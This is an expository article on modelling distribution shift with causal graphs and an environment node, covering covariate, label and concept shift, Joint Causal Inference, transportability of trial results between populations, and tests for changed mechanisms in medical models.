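# Describing distribution shift with causal graphs and an environment variable, and the limits of that description

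## How an environment node in a causal graph describes a shift

Distribution shift occurs when a model's training data and the data it meets in use come from different joint distributions. For a model that predicts a label Y from inputs X, this means P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y). The settings that the data come from, such as hospitals, cities or periods, are called environments. Distribution shift is also commonly called dataset shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) recommended that term in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* after finding half a dozen rival terms in the literature, including "changing environments" and "fractures between data".

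That inequality holds in many situations that call for quite different remedies. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented case in which a model that predicts sepsis works well at the hospital where researchers developed it and badly at a second one. The inputs have different distributions at the two sites, so investigators try a standard correction, reweighting the data, but performance hardly improves. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements. To see that, the investigators need to know how the data were generated, and a causal graph with one extra node for the environment is a way to record this.

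### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. The nodes with arrows into Y are Y's parents, and the nodes reachable by following arrows forward from Y are its descendants. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes, since adding a variable that carries the influence can make a direct cause indirect (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). Leaving out an arrow from one variable to another means assuming that the first does not directly cause the second. A double-headed arrow usually marks a hidden common cause, which is an unmeasured variable that influences two measured ones, and leaving it out means assuming there is no such cause. For now, the graphs are also acyclic, meaning that no variable is its own descendant.

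What the graph does for probability is to shorten the joint distribution. Any joint distribution is a product of conditional distributions, each variable given all the earlier ones. If each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its parents, the product becomes

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Judea Pearl's textbook chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* illustrates this with a pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The joint distribution is P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet). The season affects slipperiness only through wetness, so it does not appear in the last factor.

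Each factor summarises a mechanism, the process that sets a variable from its direct causes. One can also write the mechanism as an equation, Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is noise from outside the graph. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use "mechanism" for both the function and the conditional distribution P(effect | cause), but not for P(cause | effect). P(cause | effect) is derived from both the mechanism and how common the causes are.

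Mechanisms are assumed to be separable, so that one can change while the others stay the same. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the first rule no longer holds but the second still does. Schölkopf and colleagues make a related assumption about changes over time, that a change in P(effect | cause) gives no reason to believe that P(cause) changes at the same moment. They consider this plausible for gene splicing, since the basic splicing machinery may be the same in species whose genomic sequences differ. No theorem guarantees this assumption about how nature (or a hospital) is organized, but if it is roughly right, most shifts should change only a few factors of the product.

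### Reading independence from the arrows

The rule for getting independences out of a graph is called d-separation. It works on paths, where a path is any unbroken route between two nodes, with or against the arrows. Three patterns do all the work:

- In a chain, A → B → C, the outer variables are dependent, and they become independent once B is known. The season tells you something about slipperiness, but nothing more once you know whether the pavement is wet.
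- In a fork, A ← B → C, the same holds. Rain and sprinkler go together because of the season; within a season they don't.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, it is the other way round. A and C are independent, and knowing B makes them dependent. If the pavement is wet and it hasn't rained, somebody probably had the sprinkler on.

*Supplement to Probabilistic Causation* (Hitchcock, 2010) gives the general definition of d-separation. A set of variables Z d-separates X from Y if every path between them contains either a non-collider in Z or a collider that is outside Z and has no descendant in Z. X and Y are then independent given Z.

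A separation in the graph implies an independence in the data, but inferring a separation from an observed independence requires a further assumption called faithfulness, which rules out accidents such as two effects that cancel exactly. Even then, the graph may remain ambiguous. As Ni (2026) stresses in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a chain and a fork imply the same independence, so independence tests cannot tell them apart.

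### Adding the environment

To describe a shift, we add a node E whose value shows which environment a data point comes from (1 for the first hospital, 2 for the second). E is often drawn as a square. An arrow from E to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between environments, and if there is no arrow, the mechanism is the same in all of them. In the product above, every factor whose variable has an arrow from E gets a subscript e, as in P_e(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), and the other factors are unchanged.

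Drawing an arrow from the environment node to a variable assumes very little, since the change it permits may be of any size, including none. Leaving an arrow out is the substantive claim, and Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, says explicitly that the absent arrow encodes the assumption. A selection diagram is closely related. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) builds one by pointing a square node at every variable in the "shift set", and acknowledges that in practice people often have only partial knowledge of that set. Testing for the arrows with data from several environments can sometimes help.

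An arrow from E also doesn't show which part of a mechanism changes. Schölkopf and colleagues objected early on that conditional independences cannot express every kind of invariance they had in mind. The function f might be the same in two hospitals while the noise U differs. Knowing this is useful, because data from both hospitals can then be used to estimate f, but the graph has the same arrow from E as it would if f differed.

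If Z d-separates E from Y in the graph, then P(Y | Z) is the same in every environment the graph allows, and is called stable. Butler and colleagues give a lung cancer graph in which smoking causes cancer, cancer causes weight loss, and age, occupation and socio-economic status confound the relation between smoking and cancer. They write that screening covers people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked, and that everyone else is tested only after going to a doctor with symptoms. If a new policy widened screening, doctors would catch some cancers earlier, in patients who are less ill and have lost less weight, so Butler and colleagues draw a single arrow from the policy to weight loss.

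Every path from the policy to cancer now runs into weight loss as a collider. P(cancer | smoking) is therefore stable, but adding weight loss as an input opens a path and makes P(cancer | smoking, weight loss) unstable. Including weight loss will probably improve accuracy on the training data but reduce it after the policy changes. The graph arguably needs a second arrow from the policy, this one to the target, because the target is the *diagnosis* of lung cancer and wider screening should produce more diagnoses. With that arrow, P(cancer | smoking) is no longer stable either.

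### The four basic shifts

Suppose the only variables besides E are an input X and a label Y, with no hidden common cause. Either X causes Y or Y causes X, and E can point to either variable. This gives four graphs with a single arrow from E, and each has a name.

| Causal direction | E points at | May differ between environments | Same in every environment | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X | P(X) | P(Y given X) | covariate shift |
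| X → Y | Y | P(Y given X) | P(X) | concept shift |
| Y → X | Y | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | label shift |
| Y → X | X | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | conditional shift |

The fourth column follows from d-separation. Covariate shift is the chain E → X → Y, in which conditioning on X blocks the path from E to Y. Concept shift is the collider E → Y ← X, so E and X are independent unless we condition on Y. The lower two rows are the same patterns with X and Y swapped.

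Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate covariate shift and concept shift with a numerical example. It has one input, whose training values cluster around −2 and 2. The label is almost always 0 when the input is well below zero and almost always 1 when it is well above. Under covariate shift, the clusters move to −1 and 1, but the rule for the label stays the same. Under concept shift, the clusters stay where they were, but the rule changes so that label 1 now applies to inputs in a band around zero.

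Schölkopf and colleagues warn that covariate shift can harm a model's predictions even though P(Y | X), which the model is meant to learn, does not change. A model fitted to finite data may favour a simple function that is accurate where training inputs were plentiful. If the new inputs lie elsewhere, that function may approximate P(Y | X) poorly.

The clean separation in the concept shift row also depends on Y having no effects among the inputs. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) explains this for larger graphs. If Y's mechanism changes and Y has no descendants, the distribution of the inputs stays the same. If some of the inputs are effects of Y, the change can spread to them and alter P(X) as well. The paper also covers a change in the mechanism of an input that is further upstream and not a parent of Y. The distribution of Y given *all* its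 parents then stays the same, but the distribution of Y given a more remote cause may change, because the route from that cause to Y passes through the altered mechanism. So P(Y | X) can change for a badly chosen X even though Y's own mechanism has not.

When E has several arrows, the shift is a compound shift. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where both factors change, because they considered it rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues think that compound shifts are more common than not in healthcare. Their view seems the safer working assumption for hospitals, since patients, staff and machines all tend to differ at the same time at a new site.

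Authors use these names differently, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues apply "covariate shift" only where X causes Y, and "concept shift" to both the second and fourth rows of the table. They also found a published definition of covariate shift that requires P(Y | X) to change, the opposite of the usual definition. Butler and colleagues call the fourth row "anti-causal features shift". *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses "target shift" for the third row and "generalized target shift" for the third and fourth together. Schölkopf and colleagues use "concept drift" for a change in the function while the noise stays the same. Barboza and colleagues nearly reverse the usage most readers would expect, with "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution and "distributional shift" only for a change in P(Y | X).

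### Disease and symptom when prevalence rises

Of the shifts in the table, label shift is the one people's intuition most often gets wrong. For example, say a disease causes a symptom in 90% of the people who have it, and 10% of healthy people have the symptom too. An outbreak then raises the share of the population with the disease from 10% to 50%.

Before the outbreak, 100 of 1,000 people are sick. The symptom is present in 90 of them and in 90 of the 900 healthy people, so the chance of disease given the symptom is 90 in 180, or 50%. During the outbreak, 500 of the 1,000 are sick. The symptom is present in 450 of them and in 50 of the 500 healthy people, so the chance of disease given the symptom is 450 in 500, or 90%. The chance of disease without the symptom also rises, from about 1% (10 in 820) to 10% (50 in 500).

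The graph is E → disease → symptom. The mechanism that turns disease into symptoms is the same in both periods, but P(disease | symptom), which a diagnostic model learns, rose from 50% to 90%. The d-separation criterion predicts this, because knowing the disease blocks the path from E to the symptom, while knowing the symptom doesn't block the direct arrow from E to the disease. By Bayes' rule in odds form, the symptom multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9 both before and during the outbreak, but the prior odds rose from 1:9 to 1:1.

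*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) motivates its methods with an outbreak of this kind. The repair, if one knows the new prevalence P′(Y), is the formula that Schölkopf and colleagues give:

P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P′(Y) / P′(X).

Here P′(X) is the sum of P(X | Y) P′(Y) over the values of Y. The new prevalence is often unknown because the new patients have no confirmed diagnoses yet, but we can calculate it from the share of people with the symptom. If the new prevalence is q, that share is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), so an observed share of 50% gives q = (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.5. This works because the symptom is more common among the sick than among the healthy. If it were equally common in both groups, the share would be the same for every q. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) develops the idea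 for machine learning, using a trained classifier's predictions in place of the symptom.

All of this depends on there being no arrow from E to the symptom. Suppose the symptom rate rises from 18% to 50% because a pollen season gives healthy people the same cough, while prevalence stays at 10%. Then, of every 1,000 people, 500 have the cough and 90 of those are sick, which is 18%. If E pointed at the disease instead, the same rise would mean that 90% of people with the cough are sick. We can't tell the two cases apart from data on coughs alone.

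The example also shows why the causal factorisation is the convenient one. The outbreak changes only one factor of P(disease) × P(symptom | disease), but it changes both factors of P(symptom) × P(disease | symptom), by amounts that depend on each other. Definitions that mention only what changes fail to distinguish the types of shift here. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes covariate shift as "P(X) changes", label shift as "P(Y) changes" and concept shift as a change in P(Y | X). Taken literally, these definitions classify the outbreak as all three types of shift.

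Rising prevalence changes P(disease | symptom) except when the symptom occurs in all of the sick and none of the healthy. In that case, P(disease | symptom) is 100% at any prevalence. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the assumptions of covariate shift and label shift can then both hold, even though Y causes X. This is an example of the failed faithfulness mentioned above, because the open path from E to the disease would normally make them dependent given the symptom, but in the data they are independent given the symptom.

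### Joint Causal Inference

*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) gives the most careful account of what must be true of the world for adding the node E to be legitimate. Its framework, Joint Causal Inference (JCI), is meant for causal discovery, which means working out a graph from data, but anyone who draws an environment node makes some version of its assumptions.

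Mooij and colleagues divide the variables into system variables, which describe the thing under study, and context variables, which describe circumstances such as the experimental treatment, the laboratory, the time of day or the patient population. The modeller chooses how to make this division. Mooij and colleagues then pool the datasets from all contexts into one table, with a column for each context variable, and treat those columns like any others. If a system variable follows mechanism A in one context and mechanism B in another, its equation in the pooled model includes the context variable that determines which mechanism applies, and that context variable is one of its parents. The pooled model therefore represents a shift between datasets as an ordinary dependence between variables.

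The simplest example is a randomised trial. A coin flip C determines who gets aspirin and who gets a placebo, and X is the severity of the headache two hours later. C is constant within each group, so data from one group alone cannot show its effect. A dependence between C and X in the pooled data shows that the treatment affects headache severity.

An environment variable can also distinguish a causal effect from hidden confounding. Hours spent playing violent computer games correlate with aggressive behaviour among pupils, perhaps because the games cause aggression and perhaps because a hidden disposition causes both. Suppose that some of the data come from before a government ban that affects how much pupils play, and some from after it. If play causes aggression and nothing hidden causes both, then ban → play → aggression is a chain, and the ban and aggression are independent given play.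 If a hidden disposition does cause both, play is a collider between the ban and that disposition, so conditioning on play makes the ban and aggression dependent. This test assumes faithfulness and that pupils' behaviour did not bring about the ban.

The framework requires only Assumption 0, that a single causal model covers both system and context variables. Three more assumptions are optional, and Mooij and colleagues leave the modeller to decide case by case which to adopt.

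Assumption 1 is that no system variable causes a context variable. This is easy to accept when the context variable is age, or an experimental treatment given before all the measurements. It fails when a doctor chooses a patient's treatment based on examination results, if the results are system variables and the treatment is a context variable.

Assumption 2 is that context and system variables share no hidden common cause. This is harder to justify, and randomisation alone does not guarantee it. Mooij and colleagues describe an experiment to test whether sugar makes plants grow. A coin flip decides which plants get sugar dissolved in water every day and which get nothing. If the analyst records only "sugar" as the context, the coin flip is a hidden common cause of sugar and growth, because it also determines which plants get water, and water makes plants grow. An analyst who makes Assumptions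 1 and 2 will wrongly conclude that sugar makes them grow. The placebo effect arises in the same way in a trial that is not double-blind, where the drug corresponds to the sugar and medical attention to the water. Assumption 2 would hold if the analyst recorded all the context variables. The analyst could instead drop the assumption, but then the data could not distinguish an effect of sugar from a hidden common cause.

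This is a serious problem for a node labelled "hospital", because the label stands for many things that differ between sites, and patients are not assigned to hospitals at random. Mooij and colleagues find a milder version of the problem even in a well-run laboratory experiment on immune cells. The experimenters stirred the cells before dividing them into batches, so it is reasonable to think the batches were random. But different assistants may have handled different batches, at different times of day. The experiment therefore gives good evidence for an effect of the batch, but weaker evidence for an effect of the chemical added to it.

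Under Assumption 3, which concerns only the relations among the context variables, the modeller links every pair of them by a double-headed arrow and draws no single-headed arrows between them. These arrows may misdescribe the true relations among the contexts, but this usually doesn't matter. Mooij and colleagues prove that, under Assumptions 0 to 2, one can replace the true relations with these generic ones without affecting the causal relations that involve the system or losing any separations, provided the distribution of the contexts contains no conditional independences. With a single node E there are no pairs, so Assumption 3 adds nothing. Assumptions 1 and 2 then mean that every edge at E is an arrow pointing away from it, as in the four basic shifts.

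### Is E a random variable?

In JCI the context variables are random variables, and their distribution is in practice the share of the pooled records that comes from each context. These shares depend on the accidental sizes of the datasets, but Mooij and colleagues argue that under reasonable assumptions the conclusions of causal discovery do not depend on those sizes.

Dawid takes the other view, that a decision to give a patient the active treatment is a choice and has no probability. In Dawid's basic example, T is the treatment a patient receives, Y is the response, and F is a regime indicator with three values, for when someone imposes the treatment, someone imposes the control, or no one intervenes. The statement "Y is independent of F given T" means that the distribution of Y given T is the same in all three regimes. This makes sense without assigning any probability to F. *A Formal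 Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) gives the indicator the logical status of a parameter that specifies which distribution is operating. Butler and colleagues favor this reading for environments. They remark that it is useful to number datasets as before and after COVID-19, but generally not useful to put a probability distribution over the two numbers.

Reading the environment as an index restricts which independence statements are meaningful. In "A is independent of B given C", A cannot include an index, and every index in the problem must appear in B or C. For example, "the symptom is independent of the period, given the disease" is valid, but "the period is independent of the symptom, given the disease" is not, because it refers to the probability of a period, and an index has no probability distribution.

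The two readings give the same answers for the four basic shifts, but they differ when we average over environments. In the disease example, suppose we pool 1,000 people from each period. Of the 680 with the symptom, 540 are sick, so P(disease | symptom) in the pooled table is 79%. If we pool 3,000 people from the first period with 1,000 from the second, it is 69%. Neither figure is right for either period, and they differ only because of how many records we took from each. If E is a random variable, these pooled probabilities are defined, and a careless analyst might report one. The index reading rules them out because it makes every probability conditional on a value of E.

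Using several indicators creates a further difficulty. In some proofs, Dawid treats the indicators as random and mutually independent so that the ordinary rules apply. He considers this harmless because the conclusions mention only distributions given the indicators. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) disputes this, arguing that the conclusions can fail without further assumptions about which values the indicators take. For example, if a hospital always changes its scanner and its protocol on the same day, neither varies while the other is held fixed. Each then looks irrelevant given the other, even though the images may have changed completely. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) guards against some of this by restricting which pairs of indicators may appear together in a statement. The problem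 does not arise with a single E, but it does when an analyst splits "hospital" into its components.

Dawid also reads less into the rest of the graph than Mooij and colleagues do. Dawid holds that the causal content of an augmented graph consists entirely of the independences it encodes, and that an arrow between two ordinary variables does not by itself imply that one affects the other. On that view, E → disease → symptom means that the symptom rates among the sick and among the healthy are the same in both periods. That is enough for the whole calculation from 50% to 90%, but it gives no reason to expect the rates to be the same. That expectation rests on the claim that diseases cause symptoms, and on Schölkopf and colleagues' assumption that such a mechanism does not change merely because its cause has become more common.

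## Age and language skill in two cities: the same data, two graphs

The environment node can help with questions about the effects of treatments as well as with prediction. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) imagine that researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles to estimate the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y. The researchers also want to know the effect in New York, where they can collect data on people but can't run a trial. In the data, New Yorkers differ from people in Los Angeles in some characteristic Z. Whether and how the researchers should correct for this difference depends on what Z is and why it differs.

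The notation P(y | do(x)) means the distribution of the outcome when someone sets the treatment to x for everyone. It can differ from P(y | x), the distribution among people who take x by choice, because those people may be older or sicker. In the graph, setting X means deleting the arrows into X, since its usual causes no longer decide who takes the treatment. A randomised trial estimates P(y | do(x)) for the city where it takes place. An asterisk marks New York, so the researchers want to estimate P*(y | do(x)).

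### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim record the differences between the cities in a selection diagram. They describe each city with a structural causal model, a set of equations Vᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ), and assume that the two models share one causal graph (an assumption that can fail). The selection diagram contains every arrow of that graph, plus an arrow from an extra node to Vᵢ wherever the functions might differ between the cities (fᵢ ≠ fᵢ*) or the noise distributions might (P(Uᵢ) ≠ P*(Uᵢ)).

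Pearl and Bareinboim draw a separate node, labelled S, for each mechanism that may differ, but a single environment node E with several arrows gives the same separations. The name "selection diagram" is a little unfortunate, because the S nodes represent only differences between the populations themselves. Pearl and Bareinboim explicitly leave aside how researchers picked people for their samples.

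An effect is transportable if the diagram and the available data determine it uniquely. The available data are the trial in Los Angeles and ordinary observations from both cities. The simplest way to show that an effect is transportable is to find a set of measured variables Z for which

Y is independent of E given Z and X, in the graph without the arrows into X.

Among people who have the same Z and receive the same treatment, the city makes no further difference to the outcome. A set with this property is called S-admissible, and for any such set, P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z).

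Suppose the only difference between the cities is that New Yorkers seek the treatment more often, so E points at X. Suppose also that general health, which nobody measured, affects both who seeks treatment and who recovers. X is then a collider between E and health, and P(y | x) can differ between the cities. But P(y | do(x)) is the same in both, because setting X removes the arrows into it from E and health. A shift that makes predictions less accurate can therefore leave the treatment effect unchanged.

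### Reweighting by age

Let Z be age. Older people seek treatment more often and respond to it differently, so age has arrows to both X and Y. New Yorkers are older, and E points only at age. With the arrows into X deleted, the one route from E to the outcome is E → age → Y, and conditioning on age blocks it. The formula for New York then takes three steps:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

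= Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The first line averages over ages. The second holds because the treatment doesn't change anyone's age, and the third because age is S-admissible. The Los Angeles trial gives the first factor of the last line, and a New York census could give the second.

For example, suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 in the young and 0.4 in the old, and that 30% of people in Los Angeles and 60% of people in New York are old. The average effect is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26 in Los Angeles and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.32 in New York.

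Demographers have reweighted figures like this for about a century and call it standardisation. Pearl and Bareinboim add a condition for when reweighting is right, and their next example is a case where it would be wrong.

### Language skill instead of age

Suppose the researchers recorded language skill, but nobody measured age in either city. Skill has no effect on treatment or recovery. It is associated with both only because all three depend on age, so the graph has arrows from age to skill, treatment and recovery. The researchers find that 45% of people in Los Angeles and 60% of people in New York have high skill.

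Perhaps New Yorkers learn languages at a younger age, and the two cities have the same mix of ages. Then E points only at skill, and the route from E to recovery is E → skill ← age → recovery. Skill is a collider on this route and blocks it unless we condition on skill. The empty set is therefore S-admissible, so P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)), and the researchers should use the Los Angeles figure of 0.26 without adjustment.

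Alternatively, people may learn languages at the same ages in both cities, and New Yorkers may be older. In that case, the graph has an arrow from E to age, and the path E → age → recovery is open. With the same age mix as before, the effect in New York is 0.32.

The following numbers fit both explanations. To keep them simple, suppose that the treatment is new, so nobody outside the trial takes it, and that half of untreated people recover, regardless of age.

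| | Los Angeles | New York, if only language learning differs | New York, if only age differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are old | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| High skill among the old | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| High skill among the young | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| High skill overall | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Recovery without treatment | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Effect in people with high skill | 0.307 | 0.295 | 0.360 |
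| Effect in people with low skill | 0.222 | 0.208 | 0.260 |
| Average effect | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

In New York the researchers can observe only how many people have high skill and how many recover without treatment. Both figures are the same in the last two columns, and the Los Angeles trial data are the same under either explanation. A larger sample wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because they imply the same distribution of everything the researchers measured.

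Reweighting by skill gives 0.6 × 0.307 + 0.4 × 0.222 = 0.273, which is wrong in both cases. If only language learning differs between the cities, no correction is needed. If age differs, the correction is too small, because skill is an imperfect proxy for age.

It fails because it assumes that people with the same skill respond in the same way in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim derive what actually happens:

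P*(y | do(x), skill) = Σ_age P(y | do(x), age) P*(age | skill).

The effect at a given level of skill is an average of the effects at different ages, weighted by the share of people at that level who are each age. In Los Angeles, 53% of people with high skill are old. In New York, the figure is 47.5% if people there learn languages earlier, and 80% if the population is older. The effect at each level of skill therefore differs between the cities under both explanations, but if New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the differences cancel out in the overall average.

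Data from the two cities can sometimes count against a graph. If untreated recovery did depend on age, and only language learning differed between the cities, the recovery rate would be the same in both, so a difference would refute that explanation. Equal rates wouldn't confirm it, because the table shows that the rates can also be equal when the ages differ. To choose between the two graphs, the researchers need to know something about age in New York. If the ages do differ, they also need the ages of the people in the trial, because without them they don't have the 0.2 and the 0.4.

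### A marker between treatment and outcome

In a third example, Z lies on the route from treatment to outcome. Researchers sometimes use a surrogate marker, such as cholesterol level, to predict a drug's effect on a disease that is slow or expensive to observe. Pearl and Bareinboim take the two populations to be the same place at different times. A first trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell other products that lower it, and cholesterol then responds differently to the original drug. E points at cholesterol. The drug also affects the disease by other routes, and something unmeasured influences both who takes the drug and who falls ill. The formula becomes

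P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x).

The weights are now the cholesterol levels of people who take x in the new period, where the age formula used the whole population. This requires that no hidden common cause links the drug and cholesterol, so that P*(z | do(x)) = P*(z | x). If there is one, P(z | x) may have changed only because different people now take the drug, and the researchers may need a second trial, though one that measures only cholesterol. (The version of the formula that Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, prints has P(y | z, x) as its first factor. That is equivalent only if nothing unmeasured affects both drug use and disease.)

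In each of these formulas, no term may both contain a "do" and depend on E. The terms with a "do" come from the trial, and the terms that depend on E come from observations in the target population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds such a formula whenever one exists.

Sometimes the available data don't determine the treatment's effect in New York. The simplest graph where this happens has an arrow from X to Y, a hidden common cause of the two, and an arrow from E to Y. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this with two models that agree on all the available data. In both, a hidden fair coin U decides who takes the treatment, so X = U, and in Los Angeles Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ. In New York, Y is 1 exactly when X and U agree under the first model, and always 1 under the second. As long as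 New Yorkers choose for themselves, X and U always agree, so Y is 1 for everyone under either model. If someone gave all of them the treatment, Y would be 1 for half of them under the first model and for all of them under the second.

### Knowledge from outside the graph

One can use a selection diagram to work out what follows from an assumption about where two populations differ, but the assumption has to come from outside the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that making this assumption takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one population. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes the standard setting as one in which the variables, the graph and the set of mechanisms that may differ are already known.

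In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, the philosopher Khosrowi (2021) objects that methods like this one specify when an inference is valid but offer little help in supporting its premises. Another worry, which philosophers call the extrapolator's circle, is that to justify the premises, researchers might have to learn so much about New York that they could answer the question without the trial in Los Angeles.

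How serious this is depends on which premise needs support. Researchers could use a census to check whether New York's residents are older, but they would still need the Los Angeles trial to learn about the treatment. The missing arrow from E to the outcome is much harder to support. To check directly that the treatment helps old New Yorkers as much as old people in Los Angeles, researchers would have to run a trial in New York, and then they wouldn't need the Los Angeles trial. Without a New York trial, they have to rely on biology or on how the effect has varied across other cities.

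Reweighting by the available variables wasn't enough to reconcile two real trials. The Meis trial found that a synthetic hormone protected against preterm birth, and a later trial, PROLONG, found approximately no effect. *Clarifying contradictions* tried to reconcile them by adjusting for the measured differences between the participants, several of which were large. Carrying the PROLONG result over to the Meis population did not bring back the protective effect. Carrying the Meis result over to the PROLONG population with the study's machine-learning method gave a strongly protective estimate, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The trials may have differed in something that nobody measured, or chance may have played a part.

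### Bounds when the answer is not determined

Assumptions that don't determine a single answer may still rule out many. Suppose the Los Angeles trial recorded age, only the age mix differs between the cities, and nobody knows the ages of New Yorkers. The effect in New York is still a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.4, so it must lie between them. One can also calculate it for a range of plausible age mixes. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* develops such methods and explains that they don't extend to a variable that the trial also didn't measure, as was the case with language skill.

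In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) give a general method for computing bounds. Among all the models that fit the selection diagram and reproduce the data from the source environments, they look for the one in which the quantity of interest, such as a classifier's error rate, is highest in the target environment. Any mechanism that E points at can take any form in the target.

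This search is finite for discrete variables. If X and Y are binary and X causes Y, Y can respond to X in four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Any mechanism amounts to a set of probabilities for those four responses, and the response may be correlated with X if there is a hidden common cause. The search is then an optimisation over these probabilities, and Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, meaning that no lower one would hold for every model that fits. For larger problems, they use neural networks to represent the mechanisms.

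In one of their simulations, a classifier that relies on an input whose mechanism may change has error rates of 1% and 4% in two source environments, but 90% in the worst target environment that the method finds. Another classifier uses only an input that copies the label 90% of the time, by a mechanism that all the environments share, so its error can't exceed 10% however much the other mechanisms change. Bounds can also guide experiments. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use them to rule out actions that cannot be the best choice in the target environment, so those actions don't have to be tried there.

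When E points directly at the outcome, the graph alone often gives only wide bounds on the answer, and narrowing them requires knowledge that the arrows don't express. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, illustrate this with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette in Los Angeles, in which 17.5% of players and 1% of non-players die. In New York nobody plays, and 5% die over the same period. Other causes of death are evidently more common there, so E points at death and the trial result is not transportable. But the game itself presumably works the same way in both cities. Suppose that in both cities it kills the same proportion of those who would otherwise survive, and saves the same proportion (if any) of those who would otherwise die. Then between 16.8% and 20.8% of New Yorkers would die if everyone played.

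If we also assume that the game never saves anyone, we can calculate the answer exactly. In Los Angeles, the game killed 16.5 of every 99 people who would otherwise have survived, or one in six, as expected with a six-chamber revolver. In New York, 5% would die anyway and the game would kill a sixth of the other 95%, for a total of 5% + 15.8% = 20.8%.

Cinelli and Pearl also tried the method on real trials of vitamin A for children in Indonesia. From the results in Aceh, and the 95.4% survival rate of untreated children in West Java, they predicted that between 96.2% and 99.2% of treated children in West Java would survive. When they also assumed that vitamin A never causes a death, they predicted 96.7%. The trial in West Java found 96.8%. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and it depends on most of the deaths being from diseases that vitamin A can affect, such as measles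 and diarrhoea. If many children die of other causes, the proportion of deaths that vitamin A prevents may differ between the two places, and the bounds no longer follow.

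## Skin and intensive-care models moved to new patients: finding the arrows in data

An analyst with data from both environments doesn't have to assume every arrow from E. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to find the arrows empirically. They studied two medical models whose accuracy for different groups of patients changed between the source environment, where the model was trained, and the target environment, where the patients came from somewhere else. Using the Joint Causal Inference framework, they drew a graph for each model and tested every variable in it for an arrow from E.

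### Testing for an arrow

Comparing a variable U between environments isn't enough to test for an arrow from E to U, because U also changes when its parents do. Suppose that a skin cancer occurs in 1% of young patients and 10% of old patients at each of two clinics, and that 20% of patients at the first clinic and 60% at the second are old. The overall rates are 2.8% and 6.4%, although the clinics differ only in their patients' ages.

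Schrouff and colleagues therefore weight the records so that the parents have the same distribution in both environments. The test for a variable U goes as follows:

1. Split each dataset into one part for working out the weights and another for the comparison.
2. Train a classifier to predict from U's parents which environment a record comes from.
3. Use the classifier's probabilities to give each record a weight, which is higher the rarer its parent values are in its own environment. (If U has no parents, skip the weighting.)
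4. Compare the weighted mean of U in the two environments with a t-test.
5. Repeat this on resampled data and combine the results into one p-value. If it is below 0.05, draw an arrow from E to U.

In the example, the weights make young and old patients count equally at both clinics. The weighted cancer rate is then 5.5% at each clinic, so there is no reason to draw an arrow from E to cancer.

If the mechanism is the same in both environments, the weighted means must be equal, so a difference between them is evidence of an arrow. But equal means don't show that the mechanism is the same. If the second clinic's cancer rates were 4% in the young and 7% in the old, its weighted rate would still be 5.5%, and the test would not detect the difference in mechanism.

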